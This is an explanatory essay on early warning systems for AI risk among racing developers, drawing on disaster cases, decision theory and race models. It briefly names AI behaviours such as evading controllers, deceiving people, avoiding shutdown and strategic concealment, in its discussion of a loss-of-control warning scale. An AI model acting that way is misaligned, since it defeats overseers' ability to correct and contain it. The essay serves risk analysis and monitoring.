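# Early warning systems for AI risk when developers are racing

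## What an early warning system does and what a technology race is

An early warning system assesses a risk, monitors for signs of it, passes on warnings and prepares a response. Public authorities run such systems for floods, volcanic eruptions and disease outbreaks. Researchers now ask whether something similar could warn of dangers from advanced AI, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or one that evades the people meant to control it. Acting on a warning is harder with AI because the companies that would have to respond are competing, and any company that stops to deal with a danger loses time to its rivals.

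Suppose a laboratory's tests suggest, but not conclusively, that its next model is dangerous. Checking the results, and building safeguards if they hold up, would take months, and a rival may be about as far behind. If the laboratory waits, the rival may overtake it and release a comparable model after less testing. The laboratory would then have lost its lead without protecting anyone. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, contains a similar scenario. A leading company has an AI system that speeds up its own research, and its executives argue that they must keep going at full pace to solve control and security problems before less cautious developers build something equally powerful. According to the study, the best time to intervene is before that acceleration starts. The evidence is also likely to be weakest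 then.

### The four functions

The *early warning system* entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines such a system by its purpose, which is to enable people to take timely action before a hazardous event. Detection alone does not meet that definition. *Basics of early warning*, an older guide the office published under its former name, UNISDR, divides the work into four functions and gives questions for testing each. The questions can be applied to an AI developer with little change.

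| Function | Questions for testing it | Counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Do people know the hazards, and who is vulnerable to them? | An account of which capabilities could do serious harm, and how |
| Monitoring and warning | Are the measurements the right ones? Can accurate warnings come in time? | Tests of new models for those capabilities, and a watch on models in use |
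| Communication | Do warnings reach everyone at risk, and can people understand and use them? | A route from the testers to those who decide on training and release, and to outsiders who need to know |
| Capacity to respond | Are the plans current and tested? Are people ready to react? | Safeguards ready for use, and someone with the authority to stop work |

The Colombian town of Armero had parts of such a system in 1985. Unrest at the volcano Nevado del Ruiz, 45 kilometres away, had begun about a year earlier with a swarm of earthquakes. USGS's *Lessons Learned from the Armero, Colombia Tragedy* (2009) recounts that a visiting UN geologist advised the authorities to install monitoring equipment, draw a hazard map and plan evacuations. Colombian scientists asked for help from abroad and received a few seismographs without proper instructions. Scientists gave the hazard map to officials on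 7 October, and a newspaper printed it a couple of days later. It showed where mud would flow if an eruption melted the summit ice, but nobody ordered an evacuation because of it, the volcanologist Robert Tilling said in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Contend Disaster Warning Often Is Ignored*.

On the night of 13 November the volcano erupted, hidden by a rainstorm. The mayor and the priest had assured the townspeople they were safe, and people who experienced the eruption had no quick way to warn Armero. The mud arrived about two hours later and killed 23,000 people. According to USGS, that would have been plenty of time to reach higher ground.

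The time between a usable warning and the moment when action would come too late is the *lead time*. Armero had two hours counting from the eruption, or just over five weeks counting from the map, and used neither. The risk analysis was good, and although monitoring was weak, people did notice the eruption. The town lacked a way to pass the news on and a plan for acting on it. This was partly because the government did not want the expense or political damage of an early evacuation that might turn out to be a *false alarm*, a warning without a danger. A developer in a race faces the same reluctance and also, unlike Armero, has a rival that could profit if it acts on a warning.

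So much went wrong at Armero that it is a poor test of whether one broken link is enough to make a warning fail. The floods around Valencia on 29 October 2024 are a better test. Spain's weather service issued its highest alert at 7:36 in the morning. The regional government, which controls the alerts to people's phones, was slow to respond, and Donback, in *Spain floods expose flaws in Europe's early warning systems*, reports that more than 845,000 people went about their day as normal. The official message went out at 20:11. By then districts south of the city were already completely under water, according to *Assessing the Public Service Role of News Reporting*, an essay on the media coverage. It adds that newspapers and broadcasters had warned of the risk at least 72 hours in advance, so people could have known about the danger, but the instruction from someone with the authority to give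 it came late. Martin-Moreno, Garcia-Lopez and colleagues (2025) count 223 deaths and list other causes besides the late warning, including unclear lines of command and poor urban planning. A prompt message would not have saved everyone, but it would have given people most of a day to get out of the way.

When every part of an early warning system works, people can be evacuated in time. Specialists were monitoring the Birch Glacier above Blatten, Switzerland, and the authorities moved the village's 300 inhabitants out at the first signs of trouble. The glacier then collapsed, and CNR-IRPI's *The exceptional ice-rock avalanche of Blatten in Valais (CH)* reports one person missing.

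### Warning, forecast, incident report, warning shot

Two days before the Valencia flood, the weather service put the chance of torrential rain at 70 per cent (Euronews, 2024). This was a forecast, a probability attached to a future event. Even an accurate forecast becomes part of an early warning only when someone sends it to people who still have time to act, with enough information about the likely consequences to decide what to do. In AI, a projection that models will reach some level of skill by a given year is a forecast, while a test result on a particular model that leads its developer to put safeguards in place before release is a warning.

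An incident report is an account of something that has already happened. It comes too late for the harm it describes, but it may be evidence of a larger harm on the way, and then it belongs in the monitoring. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies a method from the intelligence services to this problem. The institute, a think tank, is concerned with cases where an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo the result. It separates *indicators*, the behaviours that would in theory point to such a loss of control (deceiving people, say, or avoiding shutdown), from *indications*, the documented cases of those behaviours. The indications then set a warning level:

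- Level 0: normal operation, with no indicators seen anywhere.
- Level 1: indications only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents in systems in use, or several research findings that converge on one indicator.
- Level 3: multiple incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses.
- Level 4: widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment, measurable harm.
- Level 5: control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, harm at scale and few options for containment.

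A scale like this turns scattered reports into something a decision-maker can use. But as the level rises, the evidence gets more convincing and the lead time gets shorter. A developer that wants proof before it gives up its place in a race will wait until Level 4, when the harm has already begun.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work), describes a *warning shot* as a limited disaster, well short of human extinction, that serves as a "Chernobyl moment" and turns opinion towards safety. A warning shot alarms people by hurting some of them, and nobody can arrange for it to come early enough, or to be small enough to survive and large enough to notice. The paper's model predicts little effect on the race unless the disaster also changes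 what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for instance because governments make developers liable for damage. An online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, under the heading *Will there be warning shots?*, that if humanity did respond to such a disaster by stopping the race, that would probably be because people were already worried. On that view, a warning shot depends on the fourth function, the capacity to respond, as much as any other alarm does, and can't replace it.

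### What makes a contest a technology race

A technology race is a contest in which competitors benefit from being first or ahead and safety work slows them down. Both conditions have to hold. If safety work took no time, or if being ahead brought no benefit, competitors could be careful without losing an advantage.

*To regulate or not* (2019) builds these conditions into a simple model, in which the number of development rounds needed to reach a decisive AI system represents how far off that system is. A developer can get through the rounds faster by skipping safety or ethical procedures, but it risks a setback or disaster that wipes out its own gains and leaves its competitors unharmed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes instead that a disaster permanently ends the profits of both competitors. A careful developer then can't just let a reckless one ruin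 itself, because it may be harmed too. This gives each developer a selfish reason to want the other to slow down, and to slow down itself if that would help.

In their model, two firms each choose, at every moment, how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The *safe capability level* is the highest capability that the safety work done so far can cover, and risk appears once the more advanced firm exceeds it. A firm is *racing* when it develops at full speed and *pacing* when it develops at the rate safety work advances. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026, and the heads of several competing companies soon voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the firms already in front. Even if executives agree on pacing, each firm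 may still expect its rival to press ahead if it slows down, which is the worry Fudenberg and Koh start from. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), another economic model, discusses the same worry in commercial terms, that a laboratory that slows its research may lose its leading position in the market.

### A little game theory

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The decision-makers are called *players*. Two bakers on the same street, each deciding whether to open on Sundays, are players because each one's Sunday sales depend on whether the other opens. In AI races, the players are usually companies and sometimes governments.

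A *payoff* is what a player gets from a particular combination of the players' choices, measured in whatever that player cares about. A baker's payoff from opening on Sunday might be the day's takings set against a lost day of rest. A laboratory's might combine profit, influence and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about how to weigh these.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Driving on the right is an equilibrium because no driver gains by switching to the left while everyone else stays on the right. Driving on the left is also an equilibrium, so one game can have two, and which one people end up in depends on what they expect of each other. Racing and pacing can both be equilibria in the same way. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for the players, even though none of them has a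 reason to change first.

The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard example of a bad equilibrium. Suppose two bakers on the same street are each deciding whether to open on Sunday. A baker who opens alone takes customers from the other, but if both open, they share the trade they would have had on other days and lose their day off. Each does better by opening, whatever the other does, so both open, even though both would prefer that both stayed shut. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes AI competition similarly and compares it with the nuclear arms race of the Cold War, since taking part may serve each participant's short-term interest but leave everyone worse off.

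Whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives example payoffs under which it is not. If agent B holds back, agent A gets 3 units of benefit whether it races or not, while B gets 3 if A also holds back and 0 if A races. Racing earns A nothing extra because the winner might not stay in control of the system it had hurried to build. These figures illustrate a judgement, and nobody has measured them. In the bakers' dilemma, learning about the other's plans makes no difference, because each baker does better by opening whatever the other does. With the payoffs above, neither side gains by racing against a rival that holds back, and the remaining motive to race is fear of holding back alone. This matters for warnings because information that a player can trust might remove that fear.

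The last idea is *updating*, which means revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose an estate agent tells someone viewing a flat that another buyer is coming at four o'clock. The agent would probably say so whether or not it was true, so a sensible viewer's estimate that the buyer exists hardly changes. If the viewer then meets the other buyer on the stairs, the estimate rises a lot. The size of the change depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A laboratory faces much the same problem when a rival announces a grave danger and suggests that everyone slow down, because the rival might say so even if the danger were not real.

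Work on warning systems comes from disaster management and the intelligence services, while formal models of technology races come from economics and date back to 1979, according to Fudenberg and Koh. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), combines the two. It models two competing laboratories that each have a private warning system. Each laboratory must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence, and the paper finds that a sound warning can fail at either step.

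## What an early signal is worth to one decision-maker

In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, each laboratory has a rival. The value of a warning is easier to see with a single laboratory that pays for all its safety work and bears all the damage if a danger turns out to be real. Even this laboratory can receive an accurate warning that is worth nothing to it.

The *value of information* is a decision-maker's expected loss without a signal, minus its expected loss if it gets the signal and then takes the best action. An expected loss is an average weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 counts as 10. A signal therefore has value only if it could change what the decision-maker does. For example, a rain forecast has no value to someone who always carries an umbrella or to someone who doesn't own one.

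Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, built a weather warning system on this reasoning. The system averages each action's losses over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the forecast, and picks the action with the lowest average. They tested it on heavy rain in Devon with four warning colours and four grades of rainfall, which requires a table of sixteen losses. For an ordinary member of the public, it gave more high-level warnings than the tool the UK Met Office was using. That tool combined likelihood and impact in a matrix but put no figure on the loss from a false alarm, so nobody could check whether it warned too often or too rarely.

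### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory has a new model, and the probability that it is dangerous is 0.1. If it is dangerous, it will do 100 units of damage. A safety project costs 15 of the same units and prevents 80 units of damage if it begins in time.

With no signal, the laboratory does nothing, because its expected loss is 10 without the project and 17 with it. The 17 is a certain loss of 15 plus 2 for the one-in-ten chance of losing the remaining 20.

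How likely would the danger have to be before the project was worth its price? The project saves 80 if the danger is real, so on average it saves 80 times the probability of danger. That exceeds 15 once the probability passes 15/80, or 0.19. This is the laboratory's *action threshold*, the estimated probability of danger at which a decision-maker starts a costly safety measure:

action threshold = cost of the measure ÷ loss it would avert

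Suppose the laboratory now has an alarm that detects 80% of dangers and sounds falsely in 10% of safe cases. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The alarm sounds for 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones. Since 80 of the 170 alarms are real, an alarm raises the probability of danger from 0.1 to 0.47. That is well above 0.19, so the laboratory starts the project. If the alarm stays silent, the probability drops to 0.02 and the laboratory carries on.

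Over the 1,000 models, 170 projects cost 2,550. The 80 detected dangers still do damage of 20 each, or 1,600 in total, and the 20 missed ones do the full 100 each, or 2,000. The total is 6,150, or 6.15 per model, compared with 10 without the alarm, so the alarm is worth 3.85 per model. A perfect alarm would be worth 6.5 per model. This one achieves about 59% of that, even though more than half of its warnings are false.

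Suppose the alarm is just as accurate but comes late, when the project can avert only 30 of the 100. The action threshold rises to 15/30, or 0.5. An alarm still brings the probability to 0.47, which is no longer enough. If the laboratory responded anyway, its expected loss would be 10.15, slightly worse than with no alarm. It does best to do nothing whether or not the alarm sounds, so the alarm's value is zero.

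A slightly more accurate alarm would be worth more than zero at this late stage. But even an alarm that made no mistakes would be worth only 1.5, less than half as much as the flawed alarm that came in time. A laboratory that waits for better evidence should account for how much less a late alarm is worth.

A signal can also be worthless because the danger is too great. If the damage were 1,000 and the project averted 800 of it, the action threshold would be about 0.019. Even if the alarm stayed silent, the probability would be 0.024, which is above that threshold, so the laboratory should start the project before running any test and continue it whatever the result.

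### Choosing between false alarms and missed alarms

The people who run an alarm can usually make it more sensitive, so that it catches more dangers but also gives more false alarms. A *missed alarm* is a danger that the alarm gives no warning of. The next example returns to the invented laboratory and the early project, with three settings of the alarm.

| Setting | Dangers detected | Safe cases that set it off | Probability of danger after an alarm | Expected loss | Value of the alarm |
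|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 96% | 30% | 0.26 | 7.81 | 2.19 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 0.47 | 6.15 | 3.85 |
| Insensitive | 50% | 2% | 0.74 | 7.02 | 2.98 |

The middle setting gives the lowest expected loss here because safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so even a modest rate of false alarms leads to many unnecessary projects. If each project added 5 to the loss instead of 15, the sensitive setting would be the best of the three.

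Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of calculation with records from five volcanoes in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*. A machine-learning model turned seismic readings into a score between 0 and 1, and they worked out what would have happened if the authorities had closed the area whenever the score passed a given level. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, the best level was between 0.85 and 0.90. Below 0.5, most of the cost came from needless closures, and above 0.9, most came from missed eruptions. At Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, the forecasts would have produced 40 false alarms for a single eruption and still cut losses by about 90%, because closing a summit path costs little compared with those deaths.

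These results are retrospective, and the Ontake figure rests on one eruption. They also assume that people act on every alert, even after dozens of earlier ones. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), designers in safety-critical workplaces usually set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity. Most of these alarms prove false, and operators may come to trust them less and respond more slowly. If the managers of the invented laboratory acted on only half of their alarms, the alarm's value would halve to about 1.9.

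### Whether people stop listening

Tornado warnings in the United States are a good place to look for this effect, because there are many of them and about three in four are false. That figure is the *false-alarm ratio*, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. It differs from the 10% in the worked example, which is the share of safe cases that set off the alarm. The false-alarm ratio in that example is 53%. Even with a ratio of 75%, a warning means a one-in-four chance of a tornado, which is high enough to justify a precaution as easy as sheltering in a bathroom.

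Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio (a typical difference between areas) went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. However, casualty figures don't show whether people had heard a warning and ignored it.

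In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning in their county. Where the actual false-alarm ratio was higher, people were less likely to have taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves. Yet they had little idea what the ratio was. Almost 65% put the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false, and their guesses did not predict whether they protected themselves. If people don't notice false alarms, it is hard to see how these change their behaviour. The researchers acknowledged that part of the explanation was missing and urged caution.

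*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) then looked for the effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and did not find it. A county's false-alarm ratio was not linked to whether people said they had acted on a past warning, and people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. After a false alarm, respondents mostly felt relief and gratitude. 58% said they would be more likely to follow the next warning, though 38% said they would second-guess it.

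I would not take this as a refutation.

The surveys relied on people's memory of what they had done, sometimes long before. The average respondent also lived in a county where about 87% of warnings were false, and roughly 30% lived in counties where all of them were, so false-alarm rates may have varied too little between counties for an effect to show. The casualty figures conflict with the largest surveys, so the effect is plausible but its size is uncertain.

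Experiments can at least isolate the effect of forecast errors. In one by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, described in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, participants received forecasts for ten seasons and decided how many points to spend on protection. Those who often got false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed bad seasons spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they had stopped trusting the "safe" forecasts. An AI developer could have the same problem. If its tests have missed dangers before, a clean result will not reassure anyone, and the developer may pay for precautions that a better test would have shown to be unnecessary.

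Nautilus also reported on Carnation, a small town in Washington State below a 200-foot dam, where a faulty siren went off eight times in four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. But Ardid and colleagues point out that people still evacuate for tsunami warnings despite many false alarms, which suggests that trust in whoever issues the warning matters as well as the number of mistakes. They recommend presenting an alert as a sign of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, so that a quiet week afterwards doesn't look like an error. They also keep an alert in force until the score has stayed low for several days. At Whakaari, this put 7.2% of days under warning and still covered the run-up to the 2019 eruption.

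The US National Weather Service took the more obvious course and issued fewer warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reports that forecasters had raised their threshold for warning while their skill stayed the same. False alarms have become less common since 2012, but Lim and colleagues note that detections have too, and people get less notice. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and lead time affect casualties about equally. They concluded that the service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse, so on their estimate only better forecasting would help.

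It is unclear how far this applies to AI. A laboratory's managers get far fewer alarms than residents of a tornado-prone county and can investigate each one. But they also have a stronger reason to find an alarm unconvincing, since responding is a much greater burden than sheltering in a basement for an hour.

### How early the alert must sound

Noticing a problem and responding to it both use up an alarm's lead time. A developer therefore has to set its *alert threshold*, the test result at which an evaluation raises an alarm, below the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. Several AI companies include such thresholds in their safety policies. A developer can calculate how far below the dangerous level the threshold needs to be if it knows how fast the capability is growing.

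Take another invented case, in which the quantity a test measures doubles every 4 months. The developer runs the test every 3 months and needs 5 months to put safeguards in place. At worst, the model passes the alert threshold the day after a test. The developer finds out 3 months later and is ready 5 months after that. In those 8 months the quantity has doubled twice, so the alert must sound at a quarter of the dangerous level. In general:

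alert threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^((test interval + response time) ÷ doubling time)

The alert threshold also has to allow for measurement error. If a test may show only half of a model's real ability, the threshold has to be halved again.

| Doubling time | Test interval | Response time | Possible underestimate | Alert threshold, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 5 months | none | 25% |
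| 4 months | 1 month | 5 months | none | 35% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | none | 50% |
| 2 months | 3 months | 5 months | none | 6% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 5 months | by half | 12.5% |

Monthly tests help a little in this case, and having safeguards ready in advance helps more. If growth speeds up but the alert threshold doesn't change, the developer loses its margin without noticing.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, analyze the size of the measurement error. They place danger on a single scale and estimate what a model can do by the highest level that any test detects. They assume that a model always fails tests for dangers beyond its real level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. How far it falls short depends on how sensitive the tests are. If the sensitivity is a constant *k* along the scale, the chance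 that the estimate is too low by more than a distance *s* is e^(−*ks*).

If we measure the example's scale in doublings, a sensitivity of 3 per doubling means the tests fall short by more than one doubling about 5% of the time. A developer willing to accept that risk adds one doubling to its margin and sets the alert at an eighth of the dangerous level. With a sensitivity of 1, the same assurance requires three extra doublings, which puts the alert at one thirty-second of the dangerous level. Poor tests can therefore add as much to the required margin as slow responses do.

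Real sets of tests also have gaps on the scale, and a model can improve all the way through a gap while its result stays the same. Bova and colleagues advise developers to divide their effort between tests close to the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers, because the latter limit how long a serious danger can go undetected. The arithmetic assumes steady growth, so even good coverage won't help if a single new model jumps past the whole margin.

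An early alert threshold brings more false alarms. At an eighth of the dangerous level, some alerts will concern models that never become dangerous, perhaps because progress stalls or the test measured the wrong thing. Operators of earthquake warning systems accept this trade, according to Ardid and colleagues. They set the alert below the level of shaking that would cause damage, low enough to keep the chance of a miss under an agreed limit. A developer can reduce the harm from false alarms by starting with a less burdensome response, such as further testing, because less burdensome measures have a lower action threshold.

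### Probabilities that nobody has

All these calculations start with a probability of danger, and nobody has one for a new AI model. Volcanologists can count past eruptions, even if there are only five or six for a given volcano. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes for estimating the chance of one, or the share that a test would catch. A critic could fairly say that 0.47 is a guess and that its two decimal places make it look more precise than it is.

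One answer is to use a range. If the probability of danger in the worked example lies anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2, the early alarm is worth between about 1.2 and 8.5, so the laboratory would want it at any price below about 1.2. Ardid and colleagues also used ranges, varying the cost of a false alarm and the loss from a missed eruption over several orders of magnitude. Forecasts kept a positive value across the plausible combinations, and threshold scores of about 0.65 to 0.70 worked over the widest range. They suggest that an agency start with a threshold like that and adjust it as results come in, since it can identify the best one only in hindsight.

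Break-even analysis shows how wrong the guess would have to be to change the decision. The early alarm in the example is worth having as long as the prior probability of danger is between about 3% and 51%, so the laboratory only needs to know that the probability is in that range, not that it is 10%. Similarly, if the alarm sounds in 10% of safe cases, it has to catch only about 21% of dangers to be worth having.

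An alarm helps less when people disagree as widely as they do about AI. Someone who puts the probability of danger at 1% would ignore the alarm, because even after it sounded the probability would be under 8%. Someone who puts it at 60% would also ignore the alarm, because even if it stayed silent the probability would be 25%, which is enough to justify the project. Only a more accurate alarm could change either person's decision.

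The losses may be harder to pin down than the probabilities. Economou and colleagues call them the most difficult and most important part of the assessment. They argue that a warning agency should be able to state its losses and let outsiders examine them. The losses also depend on who bears them. At Whakaari, tour operators pay for a needless closure, while visitors, workers and the emergency services suffer most from a missed eruption. The invented laboratory bore all the damage. If it bore only a quarter, the project would avert a loss to the laboratory of 20 instead of 80, and its action threshold would rise from 0.19 to 0.75. The early alarm, at 0.47, would no longer be enough for it to act, even though the danger to everyone else was the same.

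## How race models explain shortened testing

The invented laboratory in the last section had no rival. Suppose instead that the months spent on its safety project give a competitor a better chance of winning the market, and that this raises the project's cost from 15 to 40. The action threshold then rises from 0.19 to 0.5, so the early alarm, which brought the probability to 0.47, no longer justifies the project.

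The figure of 25 is a guess. Race models are attempts to work out how much safety a developer gives up for a better chance of winning when its competitors are making the same calculation. The models in this section include no warning system and treat the chance of disaster as known. They cover how much care developers take, and testing is a form of care that uses time.

### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a very simple model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the project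 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum μ, the more skill matters. Skimping can add at most one point to a score, so skill usually decides the race when μ is 5, but a mediocre team can easily beat a good one by taking risks when μ is 0.5.

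To see how safe the teams will be, suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level *s*. One team considers lowering its level by 0.01.

- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, since the prize only exists if the project succeeds.
- If it would have won anyway, which has a chance of 1/*n*, its project is now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster.

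The team keeps cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at

safety level = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Weight of skill (μ) | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

When more teams compete, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own recklessness, but cutting safety still improves its chances by as much as before. Enmity between teams makes winning more valuable to them. The risk is lower when skill matters more to the outcome, because cutting safety then improves a team's chances by less.

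In the table's first case, the two teams gain nothing from taking risks. Each wins half the time, as it would if both were completely safe, but half of the winning projects end in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach this point gradually, without any team deciding to abandon testing, as each repeatedly cuts its safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

Extra teams don't always make things worse. Suppose each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Weak teams then take the large risks, and the most capable team always wins. With more teams it is less likely that even the best is weak. By Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, at an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. At a μ of 1, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%. (They also found that giving teams more information can increase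 the danger.)

### A race in rounds

In *Racing to the Precipice* each team chooses once. The model in *To regulate or not* spreads the race over *W* rounds, and in each round a developer is either SAFE or UNSAFE. A SAFE developer pays a cost *c*. An UNSAFE one pays nothing and moves *s* times as fast. Each round, two competing developers split an income *b* in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie. An UNSAFE developer loses all its winnings with probability *p*, the chance of a disaster. It may also get caught in any round and earn nothing from that round.

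In the paper's main example of a short race, *c* is 1, *b* is 4, *s* is 1.5, *B* is 10,000 and *W* is 100. The prize is worth 100 per round, so the cost and the income hardly matter. Leaving them out, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival is SAFE | Rival is UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE developer gets | 50 | 0 |
| UNSAFE developer gets | 150 × (1 − *p*) | 75 × (1 − *p*) |

Two SAFE developers finish together and split the prize. An UNSAFE developer finishes in two-thirds of the time, so the same prize is worth 150 per round, or 75 if it has to share.

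The developers belong to a population in which the less successful tend to copy the more successful. Two thresholds then divide the range of *p*, the probability of disaster, into three zones. Everyone does better if all are SAFE when 50 exceeds 75 × (1 − *p*), which happens when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 0.33. But SAFE spreads only if it also does better on average against an even mix of SAFE and UNSAFE rivals, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78.

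- **Below 0.33**, developers do better if all are UNSAFE, and UNSAFE conduct spreads.
- **Between 0.33 and 0.78**, they would all do better SAFE, yet UNSAFE conduct spreads.
- **Above 0.78**, they do better SAFE, and SAFE conduct spreads.

At a *p* of 0.6, an UNSAFE developer gets 60 against a SAFE rival and 30 against an UNSAFE one. A SAFE developer would get less in either case, so both cut corners and get 30 each instead of the 50 each would get if both were SAFE, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.7, an UNSAFE developer would get only 45 against a SAFE rival, so two SAFE developers have no reason to change. UNSAFE conduct still spreads because a SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE rival gets almost nothing.

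The gap between the boundaries matters most for a warning system. The developers as a group should change course when the probability of disaster passes 0.33, but each one does so only when it passes 0.78. A warning that raised their estimate from 0.2 to 0.6 would change what was best for the group but not what any developer did. With five developers, the upper boundary rises to 0.94 and the lower one stays at 0.33, because a single UNSAFE developer is enough to take the prize from the rest.

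In a very long race the problem can reverse. Over a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so payoffs depend mainly on the cost of safety, the regular income and the chance of getting caught. Suppose UNSAFE developers get caught in 60% of rounds and *p* is 0.1. A SAFE developer then earns more than an UNSAFE one whatever its rival does, so SAFE conduct spreads. But two SAFE developers earn about 1 per round each, while two UNSAFE ones would earn about 1.2. For such cases, the paper recommends encouraging faster and riskier development, for instance by monitoring less.

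That advice depends on the model measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. In this example, safety procedures cost each developer half its income and protect only its own earnings. This might fairly describe a company whose faulty product ruins only itself. If a disaster also hurt the public, safety procedures would start to make everyone better off at a lower level of risk, in both the short race and the long one.

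### Who bears the harm

A SAFE developer in that model loses nothing when another developer has an accident. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. A supplement to *To regulate or not* considers disasters that also take some or all of a SAFE rival's payoff. In a short race, this doesn't move the boundaries, because a SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE one was already getting almost nothing. In a long race, where the SAFE developer has an income to lose, UNSAFE conduct becomes more common.

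Developers who could all perish together may still have reason to take risks, because each counts only its own expected losses. Suppose three laboratories each have 100 at stake. Speeding up is worth 2 to the laboratory that does it, but adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe in which all three would lose everything. The laboratory speeds up because its own expected loss is only 1, and it ignores the expected loss of 2 to the others. If all three speed up, each gains 2 but has an expected loss of 3.

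*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies this reasoning to *N* laboratories during a takeoff, the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Slowing down allows more time for safety research, which lowers the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per month if none has happened yet. The model gives the reduction in total hazard (the monthly rates added up) that would justify one more month of delay:

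- under a common rule for all laboratories: *r*
- for a laboratory choosing alone, with no prize for arriving early: *N* × *r*
- for a laboratory choosing alone, with such a prize: *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

The monthly discount rate, *r*, reflects that money is worth less the later it arrives. The prize's share of the industry's total value is π, and κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning it. The *N* in front of *r* represents the shared-harm effect. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard it adds needs a reduction three times as large before it will wait. With three laboratories and the paper's other values, the three hurdles are 0.25%, 0.75% and 8.3% a month.

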